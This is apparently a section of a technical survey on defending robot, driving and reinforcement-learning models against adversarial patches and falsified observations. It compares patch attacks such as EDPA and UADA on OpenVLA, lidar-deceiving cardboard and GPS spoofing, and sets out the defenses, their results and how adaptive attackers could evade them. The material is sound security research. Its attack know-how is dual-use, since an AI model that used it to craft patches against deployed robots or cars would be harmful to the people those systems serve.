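Here $x$ is a training image, $y$ the right answer, $t$ a random change to the scene, $f_\theta$ the model and $\ell$ a measure of its error. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Adversarial training adds an opponent, who chooses the patch $\delta$ from a set of permitted patterns $\mathcal{P}$:

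$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x\oplus t(\delta)),\,y)\big]\Big].$$

The innermost average, called expectation over transformations, is the harm a pattern does across many simulated angles and lighting conditions. The opponent picks the pattern that does the most harm on average, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce that harm.

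A low average failure rate on random patterns places no useful limit on the worst case. Suppose a robot fails on one in every million possible patterns and works normally on the rest. Its average failure rate is 0.0001%, and a training run with 100,000 random patterns has only about a 10% chance of including any of the harmful ones. An attacker with a copy of the model can use its gradients to find harmful patterns instead of searching at random.

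Adversarial training doesn't guarantee such a limit either. A color patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 adjustable values, so testing every combination is impractical. Instead, the search for harmful patches usually starts from a random pattern and changes it in small steps to make it more harmful, a method called projected gradient descent. If the search stops before it reaches the most harmful pattern, the model isn't trained to withstand that pattern.

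Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, trained one version of an object detector normally and another with random changes to brightness and geometry, and with parts of the image replaced by noise. They then optimized new patches against each version. The normal detector missed 60.0% of objects and the other 59.3%, so the random variation gave almost no protection. It also lowered accuracy on images without patches. Mean average precision fell from 0.658 to 0.603 on a common measure, though only from 0.470 to 0.465 on a stricter one.

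### Retraining OpenVLA's vision encoder

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Haochuan Xu of the University of Auckland and colleagues, applies adversarial training to a robot model. Its attack, the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), requires a copy of the vision encoder but not of the language model. It optimizes a patch to change the encoder's features for the whole image and disrupt their match with the written instruction.

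The defense retrains the encoder against such patches in a repeating cycle:

1. It updates the patch so that it distorts the current encoder's features more.
2. It pastes the patch into a batch of images from robot demonstrations.
3. It adjusts the encoder so that the patch has less effect.
4. Every 1,000 rounds, it replaces the patch with random noise and starts a new one, so that the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore a single pattern.

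If $E_0$ is the original encoder and $E$ the retrained one, step 3 minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert E(x)-E_0(x)\rVert^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert E(x\oplus\delta)-E_0(x)\rVert^2.$$

The first term keeps the features of clean images close to their old values, and the second pulls the features of patched images toward those same values. Suppose a feature was originally 10. An encoder that gives 10 without the patch and 14 with it scores 8, while one that gives 11 and 12 scores 2.5. Training minimizes this score, so it favors the second encoder even though that encoder is slightly off on clean images. The rest of OpenVLA needs no retraining because the features keep roughly their old meaning.

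The table shows the percentage of LIBERO episodes that OpenVLA completed before and after the retraining. UPA is a variant of UADA that pushes the arm's position off course. Each figure for a suite is an average over three rounds of 500 episodes.

| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 → 82.1 | 88.0 → 82.7 | 73.1 → 77.2 | 51.9 → 51.0 | 74.7 → 73.3 |
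| Random noise | 65.2 → 80.6 | 60.8 → 84.0 | 62.1 → 77.0 | 25.1 → 49.8 | 53.3 → 72.9 |
| EDPA | 0.0 → 60.6 | 0.0 → 41.4 | 0.0 → 26.1 | 0.0 → 8.8 | 0.0 → 34.2 |
| UPA | 0.9 → 53.4 | 7.9 → 56.1 | 1.1 → 31.7 | 0.4 → 13.3 | 2.6 → 38.6 |
| UADA | 1.1 → 34.6 | 7.5 → 41.2 | 1.4 → 8.4 | 0.4 → 2.6 | 2.6 → 21.7 |

The retrained robot worked almost as well with a noise patch in view as without one. It still failed about two thirds of the time under EDPA, the attack it had trained against, and more than three quarters of the time under UADA. In the Long suite, the defense helped very little against any of the three attacks. A robot can therefore learn to handle a harmless obstruction and still be easy to attack.

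Without a patch, average success fell only slightly, but it fell by more than five points on the Object suite and rose by four on the Goal suite. The researchers also point out that a training patch sometimes covers an important object. The encoder then learns to produce features for something it can't see, which could make it less reliable.

A more serious gap is that the team doesn't say whether it optimized new test patches against the retrained encoder. If the patches came from the original encoder, the results overstate the protection. In another experiment without any defense, the fine-tuned robot's success under attack rose from 0% to 25% when the team made EDPA patches using the basic OpenVLA model instead of the version fine-tuned for LIBERO. Some of the gain to 34.2% could therefore come just from changing the encoder.

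More varied training data might also help. The team noticed that the optimized patches looked somewhat like robot arms and suspects that OpenVLA's encoder gives too much weight to arms, which appear in nearly every training image. π0's early training also included images from wrist cameras, and EDPA lowered its success rate by 31 points, compared with 62 for OpenVLA-OFT. But the two models differ in many other ways, and nobody has retrained the same model with and without the extra views.

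### Repeating the attack after retraining

Lee and colleagues repeated their attack on a retrained model. To make varied training patches faster, they used a method that works on a small random sample of images at a time. It produced 25 patches in 113 hours, while a conventional method using all the available images took 49 hours to produce one. They then retrained the detector on equal numbers of clean and patched images, using a fixed set of 50 patches.

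Retraining reduced the share of objects the detector missed under these patches from 62.1% to 16.2%. But when Lee and colleagues ran the attack again on the retrained detector, the new patches made it miss 58.8%, nearly as many as before retraining.

With noise patches, by contrast, the detector missed 52.5% of objects before retraining and 17.8% afterward. As with OpenVLA, the model had mainly learned to handle obstructions.

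The 16.2% figure may be too favorable. On a strict measure, the retrained detector scored 0.755 on images with the training patches and 0.468 on clean ones. A patch shouldn't make detection easier, so the patched images were probably simpler or had already appeared in training. The result of the repeated attack doesn't depend on that figure, but it was obtained on ordinary photographs with a single detector, not on a robot in a closed loop.

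### A detector that withstood new patches

Adversarial training did much better in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* (Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues, 2022), which studied driving detectors that combine four camera images taken half a second apart. The earlier images alone didn't protect these networks, since a patch covering about 1% of the image removed most correct detections.

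During training, the researchers optimized a new patch for each batch of data, using five improvement steps. They then ran an adaptive test by generating new patches against the finished networks. The table gives average precision in percent on two collections of street recordings, KITTI and nuScenes, with mean average precision for the detectors of both cars and pedestrians.

| Recordings and objects | Normal training, no patch | Normal training, patch | Patch training, no patch | Patch training, new patch |
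|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars | 74.8 | 13.6 | 66.5 | 52.2 |
| KITTI, cars and pedestrians | 50.9 | 4.4 | 50.9 | 44.2 |
| nuScenes, cars | 73.2 | 6.2 | 74.0 | 61.9 |
| nuScenes, cars and pedestrians | 27.6 | 1.0 | 28.7 | 18.0 |

The retrained networks kept most of their precision under attack, and only the KITTI car detector lost much precision when there was no attack. This is good evidence that adversarial training can work against newly optimized patches, at least small ones.

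One reason is probably that the training patches kept adapting to the network. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues instead reused patches made in advance for the normal network, precision under a new patch in the last setting was 9.1%, compared with 18.0% when they trained with fresh patches. Optimizing fresh patches made training take five times as long. Training on faint noise across the whole image with a single improvement step was quicker, but precision under a patch reached only 2.7%.

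The test patches also had a harder task than the training patches. A training patch only had to fool the network on one batch, while each test patch had to work on every image. For any measure of harm $h$,

$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_x[h(x,\delta)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_{\delta} h(x,\delta)\big],$$

which means that one pattern for all images can't do more average harm than a separate pattern for each. This is a reasonable test for a printed sticker, which can't change as a car approaches. An attacker with a screen could change the pattern.

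The evidence on patterns made for a single scene is thin and somewhat contradictory. In one example sequence, faint noise optimized for it removed every detection by a retrained network. With a patch, the network still detected several cars, yet the researchers conclude that such patches still work.

The patches were also digital, and the researchers used the same one for all four images in a training sequence. At 50 kilometers an hour, a car travels about 21 meters between the first and last images, so a real sticker's size in the images would change greatly. A network trained on patches of constant size might not handle that as well. The researchers measured detections in recordings, so the study doesn't show whether a car would have avoided a collision.

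### Robots trained on many kinds of disturbance

Other researchers train robot models to cope with a wider range of everyday problems. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 disturbances, none of which was a patch optimized against the model. Six affect the camera image, such as blur, dead pixels and a shifted view, and three affect the surroundings, such as extra objects and changes in lighting. Five alter the robot's movements, and three alter the written instruction.

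The training method searches for the worst case mainly in the robot's movements. It looks for the small change to a correct action that increases the model's error most, and trains the model on both the original and changed actions. Guo and colleagues chose this because π0 was very sensitive to movement errors. Noise of 2.5% of the permitted range cut its success rate to 52.4%, and 5% made it fail completely.

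RobustVLA trains the model to produce the same action with and without disturbances to the input. During training, an algorithm mostly picks the disturbance that has done the most harm so far, but occasionally tries the others. This puts more weight on harmful disturbances than a plain average would, but the algorithm chooses from a short list instead of designing a new pattern pixel by pixel.

Across all 17 disturbances, RobustVLA raised success rates by 12.6 percentage points for π0 and 10.4 for OpenVLA. On a real arm with four kinds of disturbance, it beat π0 by 65.6 points when both were trained on 25 demonstrations, and by 30 points with 100. These are substantial gains in ordinary reliability, but it is an open question whether they carry over to optimized patches.

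*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 disturbances, 12 in the instruction and 16 in the image. The image disturbances include noise, compression errors, rotated or shifted views, and random patches that hide part of the scene. The random patches bring this closer to a patch defense, but they only remove information and aren't designed to exploit a weakness in the model.

Xie and colleagues split the training into two stages because they think that learning from clean images conflicts with learning from disturbed ones. Precise work requires attention to small details, while robustness requires ignoring many of them. In the first stage, the disturbances gradually become more frequent and severe. The second uses only clean examples to restore precision.

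STRONG-VLA raised OpenVLA's success rate by up to 12.6 points under disturbances used in training and 7.8 under new ones. For π0, the gains were 16.5 and 5.6 points. The smaller gains under new disturbances suggest that some of what the models learned was specific to the training set, although OpenVLA-OFT gained about 14 points under both kinds.

STRONG-VLA's difficulty measure also shows why random occlusion is a poor stand-in for an attack. It rates a hidden region by the share of the image it covers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 50-pixel square covers 5% of OpenVLA's image, so it would rate as very mild, at 0.05. But an optimized EDPA patch of that size kept OpenVLA from completing any episodes.

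### Random view rotation in a driving planner

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four recent driving planners. Each planner uses camera images to score a list of possible paths, then picks the path with the highest score. Nothing separately checks that the chosen path is safe, so a patch only has to make a dangerous path score highest.

The training for one of the planners, GTRS-Aug, resembled a defense but included no patches or other adversarial examples. In *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) rotated the camera view horizontally and adjusted the correct answers to match, so that the planner would cope with a changed viewpoint. They also trained it to tell similar paths apart, partly using scores from a slowly updated copy of itself.

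This training worked for its intended purpose. The score rose from 40.6 to 43.4 on a driving benchmark that includes artificially reconstructed scenes with blur and distortion. This gain reflects both the rotations and the extra practice with similar paths.

Bouzidi and colleagues optimized patches separately for each planner and inserted them on the back of a nearby vehicle in recorded images. The optimization allowed for rotation, shifts, scaling and shearing. They also tried patches with a random texture. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which the planner's path led to a collision where the planner was at fault. The wider test, which they call "all logs", covers about half of the benchmark's 136 test recordings.

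| Planner | One recording: no patch | One recording: random | One recording: optimized | Wider test: no patch | Wider test: random | Wider test: optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 16.7 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 8.3 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 16.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 8.3 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

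On the single recording, GTRS-Aug had the smallest increase in collisions, and Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that its training partly protected it. But the collision rates change in steps of 8.3 percentage points, so the recording probably contained only about 12 usable scenes. If so, GTRS-Aug had one extra collision, while the others had two or three.

The wider test contradicts the explanation, because GTRS-Aug's collision rate rose by 6.5 points, more than the other two GTRS planners' rates. Its overall driving score fell by 7.4%, compared with 2.9% for GTRS-DP and 3.3% for GTRS-Dense. The planners differ in more than their training, so this doesn't prove that rotating the view is useless against patches. A fair test would attack versions of GTRS-Aug trained with and without the rotations.

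Random patches hardly affected any planner in the wider test, so training on them would correct little. The errors that matter appear only when someone optimizes the pattern.

These results probably overstate the danger of a single printed patch. The researchers optimized a new patch for each recording and tested it on the same scenes. The benchmark then simulated the car following its chosen path without generating new camera images, so the car couldn't correct its course.

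Adding random variation while the car is driving didn't reliably help either. Bouzidi and colleagues tested this against faint changes to individual pixels, not patches. Smoothing the image reduced DiffusionDrive's score loss from 57.8% to 33.0%, and random color changes reduced it to 45.9%. The same measures made little difference to the GTRS planners, and random noise increased GTRS-Dense's loss from 46.6% to 50.9%. The researchers suggest training planners to prefer safe paths by a wider margin, or adding a geometric safety check after the planner chooses a path, but tested neither.

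### Retraining compared with a simple physical check

Adversarial training can also target later modules. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* describes an attack in which two pieces of cardboard near a parked car distorted the box that the lidar software drew around the car, so the prediction module forecast that the car would pull out into the road.

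The team then trained the prediction module for ten more passes over data that included attacked examples. This reduced the collision rate in their simulated tests only from 40% to 35%. Without an attack, the average error at the end of a predicted path rose slightly, from 2.18 to 2.22 meters. The researchers add that a defender must know the attack in advance to train against it.

A simple check on the car's movement did more. The attack often makes the parked car seem to turn abruptly, sometimes even to face the other way. A real car's heading can change by at most

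$$\Delta h_{\max} = \frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan\theta_{\max}}{L}$$

between two measurements, where $v$ is its speed, $\Delta t$ the time between them, $\theta_{\max}$ its largest steering angle and $L$ the distance between its axles. With the study's values of one radian and 2.5 meters, a car moving at one meter a second can turn by at most 18 degrees in half a second.

The software flagged a scene if the heading changed too fast at least twice, and replaced the suspicious values with physically plausible ones. It detected only 44.5% of the attacks, but the collision rate fell from 40% to 25%. Running the perception model five times with random parts switched off reduced the collision rate further, to 18%, but required much more computation.

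The study doesn't report whether the attacks were designed with any of these defenses in mind. An attacker who knows about the heading check could look for cardboard positions that shift the box without turning it too quickly. The attacker would have fewer positions to choose from, but the check would not raise an alarm.

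## Robust reinforcement learning and the price of caution

Patch training teaches a vision model to give the right output for one image at a time. With reinforcement learning, a controller can also learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over a whole drive. The rule it learns is called a policy, written $\pi$, and gives a probability for each action in each state. The policy's return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting less:

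$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

Robust reinforcement learning trains a policy to keep its return high even when its observations are false. Such a policy often has to act more cautiously, which can lower its return when nobody is attacking.

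### Acting on a falsified state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the problem its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, an attacker replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, from a permitted set $B(s)$:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

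The policy picks its action $a_t$ from the false state, but the physics $p$ applies that action to the true state. In the paper's example, a car that receives a wrong satellite position plans a route that would be safe from that position and hits a wall.

The set $B(s)$ is the threat model. The analysis also assumes that the attacker always responds to the same state in the same way. A spoofer who moves the false position a little farther every second doesn't fit this assumption, unless the state records how far the false position has moved.

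In ordinary reinforcement learning, there is always a policy that does at least as well as any other from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a policy may not exist under attack, and that choosing actions at random can sometimes beat every fixed rule.

### What caution costs a car

Suppose a car's camera shows a clear road. The road usually is clear, but an attacker can hide a stalled vehicle from the camera. The car can keep its speed or slow down. On a clear road, keeping its speed gives a return of 10 and slowing down gives 7. If a vehicle is hidden, keeping its speed causes a crash, with a return of −100, while slowing down lets the car stop in time, with a return of 2.

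The image is the same in both cases, so the car has to choose one speed for both. Keeping its speed is better if the road is clear, and slowing down is better if it isn't, so neither choice is best in every state. If a clear-looking road hides a vehicle with probability $p$, the average returns are

$$G_{\text{fast}} = 10 - 110p, \qquad G_{\text{slow}} = 7 - 5p.$$

| Choice | Road clear | Vehicle hidden | Average at $p = 1\%$ | Average at $p = 5\%$ |
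|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 | −100 | 8.90 | 4.50 |
| Slow down | 7 | 2 | 6.95 | 6.75 |

Slowing down gives a higher expected return once the attack probability $p$ exceeds 3/105, or about 2.9%. Training for the worst case ignores $p$ and uses only the lowest return of each action, which is −100 for keeping speed and 2 for slowing down. The resulting policy always slows down, which reduces the return by 30% if nobody ever attacks. The break-even probability also depends on the crash penalty the designer sets. It falls to 0.3% if the penalty is −1,000 instead of −100.

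A second sensor that reveals the hidden vehicle would remove most of the conflict. The car could then keep its speed on clear roads and slow down only when necessary, which would give an average return of 9.92 at $p = 1\%$ and 9.60 at $p = 5\%$. Both returns are higher than the car can achieve with the camera alone.

### Ways to train for the worst case

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the obvious approach of attacking the policy during training worked badly. After ordinary training, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, had a return of 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest attack. After training with attacks in half of the steps, its return was only 174 even without an attack.

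Their own method adds a penalty on action changes to the training objective:

$$\kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\, \pi(\cdot\mid \hat{s})\big).$$

For each state $s$ in the training data, the program searches for the permitted false state $\hat{s}$ that changes the action probabilities most. $D$ measures that change, and $\kappa$ sets its weight. One version of the penalty raised Hopper's return under the strongest attack to 1,403 and its return without an attack to 3,523. For Humanoid, a simulated robot that is hard to train, the return without an attack rose from 5,271 to 6,624. Robust training therefore doesn't always lower the return without an attack, perhaps because the penalty also makes difficult training more stable.

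The penalty comes from a theorem that limits how much return an attacker can take away. The loss is at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step and $D_{\max}$ is the largest change in the action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this comes to about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}D_{\max}$. But two returns can never differ by more than $200\,R_{\max}$, so the limit is useful only if $D_{\max}$ is below about 1%. The theorem explains why smaller action changes help, but it is far too loose to guarantee a useful return.

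The penalty also treats each state separately. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two bridges across a valley, one short and narrow, the other long and wide. The narrow bridge is the better choice in clear weather, but the wide one is safer in fog. A penalty on action changes encourages steady steps, but to choose the wide bridge, a policy must also consider the later consequences of a misstep.

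One way to account for such later effects is to train the attacker too. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), the attacker is a second policy that gains whatever reward the defending policy loses. The two policies train in turns, each held fixed while the other learns. The attacker can learn to set up a fall many steps ahead, but the method needs about twice as much simulator training.

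Other methods estimate the worst case without training a separate attacker in the simulator. WocaR-RL, from 2022, trains an extra network to predict the return if an attacker forces the worst possible action at every step. VALT, by Nakanishi and colleagues, assumes that the attacker gains exactly what the robot loses, so it can use the robot's own estimate of its future return to find the most harmful false observation. For one simulated robot, VALT needed one million practice steps, compared with ten million for an alternating method.

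Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, reuse episodes that ordinary training has already recorded. Their method, Advis, estimates how likely each recorded action would have been under the worst permitted observation, $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, and gives the episode the weight

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

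Suppose a successful run depended on two actions, each 80% likely normally and 40% likely under the worst observation. The run's weight is the product of the two probability ratios, $0.5^2 = 0.25$, so it counts a quarter as much toward the estimated return under attack. Over hundreds of steps, such products become extremely small or large, so Advis works with short stretches of each episode and increases the attack size gradually.

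### Returns with and without an attack

Nakanishi and colleagues tested VALT on four simulated robots in June 2025. The attacker could change every state variable, such as a joint angle or speed, by up to a fixed amount. The table gives each method's average return without an attack, followed by its return under the most harmful attack they tried. The last two columns show results for versions of VALT that model the attacker differently.

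| Robot | Ordinary training | Action penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 → −51 | 6,350 → 2,026 | 6,027 → 4,647 | 5,881 → 3,584 |
| Hopper | 3,199 → 2,979 | 3,237 → 2,947 | 3,297 → 3,212 | 3,228 → 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 → 337 | 5,840 → 5,180 | 5,901 → 3,442 | 5,604 → 4,981 |
| Ant | 6,583 → −1,953 | 6,790 → 68 | 6,332 → 1,487 | 6,719 → 2,757 |

On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS reduced the return without an attack by 45%. By the same calculation as for the car, it has the higher average return only if an attacker is present in more than 51% of episodes. On Walker2d, the action penalty barely reduced the return without an attack, and it would have the higher average return if just over 0.5% of episodes were under attack. The return lost to robustness therefore depends heavily on the task. These break-even points consider only return, and a real robot's fall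 may do more harm than its reward function reflects. The returns of some policies also varied widely from episode to episode.

To find strong attacks, Andam and colleagues ran tests, published in September 2026, in which for each policy they trained 2,328 attackers with different settings. Earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. The settings that worked best against one defense were often weak against another, so a policy can look robust only because nobody has found the right attack. The team also found that a faulty version of one step in the original penalty method had spread to the software of later studies.

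| Robot | Action penalty | Learned attacker (PA-ATLA) | WocaR-RL | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 → 3,796 | 4,294 → 1,934 | 5,666 → −89 | 4,781 → 4,111 |
| Hopper | 3,555 → 1,129 | 3,106 → 615 | 3,317 → 596 | 2,600 → 1,569 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 → 401 | 5,781 → 1,624 | 6,403 → 185 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

Advis had the highest return under attack on all three robots, but without an attack its return was 16% to 28% below that of the best method in the table. The loss relative to ordinary training may be larger, because the paper's main comparison doesn't include a policy trained that way. Even the best defense lost more than half of its return on Walker2d under the strongest attack.

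*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, June 2026) benchmarks defenses that filter a trained policy's observations instead of retraining the policy. Its scores are the average return over several attack sizes divided by the undefended policy's return without an attack, so a score of 1 means no loss.

In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, one attack lowered a policy's score to 0.59. Averaging the last three observations raised it to 0.75. In a highway simulation, the attacks did not harm a policy trained by the same method, but the averaging lowered its score from 1.00 to about 0.54. This is probably because an average of past positions lags behind the traffic. A detector that replaced suspicious observations with older ones lowered the score to about 0.16.

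The highway result contradicts the paper's abstract, which describes averaging as consistently strong. Another highway policy scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and defense, which suggests that it does much the same thing whatever it observes. Mohan and colleagues also aimed the attacks at the policies and not at the filters, so the scores don't show how well the filters would work against an adaptive attacker.

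### When the best policy is also robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that a policy can be robust without performing worse when there is no attack. They assume that no change the attacker is allowed to make turns a state into one with a different best action, and prove that the best policy without an attack is then also the best under attack. They expect exceptions to this assumption to be rare, because a small change matters only in states close to a point where the best action switches.

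If that is right, ordinary training should produce robust policies, but it usually doesn't. Li and colleagues attribute this to training that reduces the average error in a network's estimates of future return. Those estimates can still contain small pockets of large error near almost every state, and an attacker needs only one within reach.

They therefore trained policies to reduce the largest error instead of the average. In the video game RoadRunner, training on the average error gave a score of 43,795 without an attack and zero with one. Training on an approximation of the largest error gave 49,500 without an attack and 48,230 with one. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the argument to methods that learn a policy directly.

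But the attacker in these tests could change each pixel's brightness by only 1/255 of its range, which is too little to turn one traffic sign into another, as a patch can. If a sticker covers the 8 on an 80 sign with a 5, the image is the same as that of a real 50 sign, which calls for a different speed. The assumption then fails, and training can't recover the missing information from that image. A false satellite position can also break the assumption, for example by placing a car before a turn it has already passed.

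The assumption can still hold for a patch on a billboard or at the edge of a robot's table. The rest of the image shows what to do, so an ideal policy could ignore the patch and perform just as well. Any loss in performance comes from imperfect training, not from a conflict between speed and safety. Masking defenses have a similar limit, since they can certify a sign's classification only if the visible part is enough to identify it. A car can avoid the conflict by using something the patch doesn't change, such as a map or its memory of an earlier sign.

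### Certifying a minimum return

None of these training methods comes with a proof that the policy will still earn a useful return under every permitted attack. Policy smoothing can provide one. It adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation, including when the machine is in use. If the attacker's changes are small compared with the noise, the noisy observations are statistically similar with and without an attack, so the results can't differ too much.

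Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, set out the calculation. Engineers run the noisy policy many times and find a lower limit $P$ for the probability that its return reaches some value $C$. Under any attack of total size $\tau$, that probability is still at least

$$P' = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(P) - \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \tau = \sqrt{\sum_t \lVert\delta_t\rVert^2}.$$

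$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\delta_t$ is the attacker's change to the observation at step $t$. Suppose the policy reaches a return of 100 in 91.4% of 10,000 test runs. Allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence lowers this to $P = 90\%$. An attack as large as the noise gives $P' = 61\%$, so if returns can't be negative, the average return is at least 61. An attack twice as large lowers this guarantee to 24, and one three times as large lowers it to 4.

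More noise allows larger attacks but makes the policy's task harder, which lowers $P$. CAMP, the method Wang and colleagues propose, tries to improve this trade-off through training. To guarantee an average return of $\xi$, the policy can withstand attacks up to

$$\tau = \sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(P) - \Phi^{-1}(\xi/C)\right].$$

For a guaranteed return of 50 in the example, that is $1.28\sigma$. If the policy reached 100 with probability 99% instead of 90%, it would be $2.33\sigma$. CAMP can't optimize this formula directly, so it trains the policy to withstand larger changes at each step. To keep training stable, the policy also learns to imitate the choices of a second network trained on the task in the usual way.

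CAMP's guaranteed return was up to twice that of earlier training methods. However, CAMP works only for policies that choose from a fixed list of actions, such as "brake" or "change lane", so a policy that sets an exact steering angle would need a different version.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend such guarantees to designers who care about bad outcomes as well as the average. Their September 2026 study scores a policy by

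$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}[G],$$

with a negative $\beta$, so that returns that vary more from run to run lower the score. With $\beta = -0.5$, a policy with an average return of 10 and a variance of 16 scores about 6, while a steadier policy with an average of 9 and a variance of 4 scores about 8.

The team also varied how cautious the policy was during training. Moderate caution generally raised the guaranteed return, especially against larger attacks and even when the guarantee covered only the average, but too much caution lowered it. In LunarLander, the guarantee improved as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. The paper shows these results as curves. The values of $\beta$ depend on how the team scaled the rewards, so they can't be applied directly to other tasks.

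A simpler experiment with a machine that wears out suggests why moderate caution helps. Maintenance costs 2 before the machine fails and 5 after. A cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a false reading of its condition is less likely to change the decision. An overly cautious policy repairs it so early that the extra maintenance outweighs this benefit.

### Why small-change guarantees don't cover patches

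Policy smoothing limits the attacker's changes over the whole episode, and a patch uses up that limit quickly. An 18×18-pixel patch covers about 5% of an 84×84-pixel image. If the patch changes each pixel it covers by 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, $\lVert\delta_t\rVert$ is 9 in each frame, and the total over 100 frames is $9\times\sqrt{100} = 90$. To match an attack of this size, the noise would need a standard deviation of 90 on the same scale, which would leave nothing of the image.

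A spoofed position causes the same problem even though it changes only one variable. A 5-meter error at each of 100 steps has a total ℓ2 norm of 50 meters, and a car can't stay in its lane with that much noise in its position. CertVLA's masks handle large changes in a small area better, but its guarantee for a whole episode needs an extra assumption about the task.

The trained defenses don't fit these attacks well either. Most tests let the attacker change every variable by the same small amount, in a game or a simulated walking robot. A patch changes a few pixels a lot and the others not at all, and a satellite spoofer changes the position reading but not the wheel speed reading. In one respect the tests are too strict, since they let the attacker choose a new change at every step, whereas a printed patch keeps its pattern. We therefore can't use the returns above to predict how a robot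 would cope with a patch.

### Uneven perturbation sets

In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) question setting the same error limit for every state variable. They added a constant error of 0.4 to one of Hopper's state variables at a time. The robot's return was 3,548 without the error and 3,584 with it in the torso's angle, but fell to 415 with it in the torso's turning speed. A single limit for both variables is therefore too strict for the angle or too loose for the turning speed.

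They propose a separate limit $r_i(s)$ for each variable $i$ that also changes with the state:

$$B_r(s) = \{\hat{s} : |s_i-\hat{s}_i| < r_i(s) \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The user sets how much return the policy may lose, and the method searches for the largest limits that should keep the loss below that amount. The limits are smaller where errors do more harm, such as when a robot is about to fall. The exact calculation is too difficult, so Chen and colleagues use an approximation that needs only the finished policy and an estimate of how much better or worse each action is than average.

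The largest measured loss stayed within the chosen limit in 77% of 48 settings, and within 125% of it in 85%. These losses are in discounted return, which can hide later failures. For one version of Hopper, the discounted loss was 30.8, below the chosen limit of 40, but the undiscounted reward fell from 3,203 to 1,198 under the same set of limits.

The method is a tool for testing policies, not a defense, and the team hasn't used it for training. It limits changes according to how much harm the user accepts, not what an attacker can do, so it allows the smallest changes where the policy is weakest. A security test would have to base its limits on what the attacker's equipment can do. For a satellite-navigation spoofer, it might allow an error of tens of meters in position and none in wheel speed, then measure how much return the policy loses. For a patch, it would have to allow large changes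 to many neighboring pixels at once, but Chen and colleagues leave such links between variables to future work.
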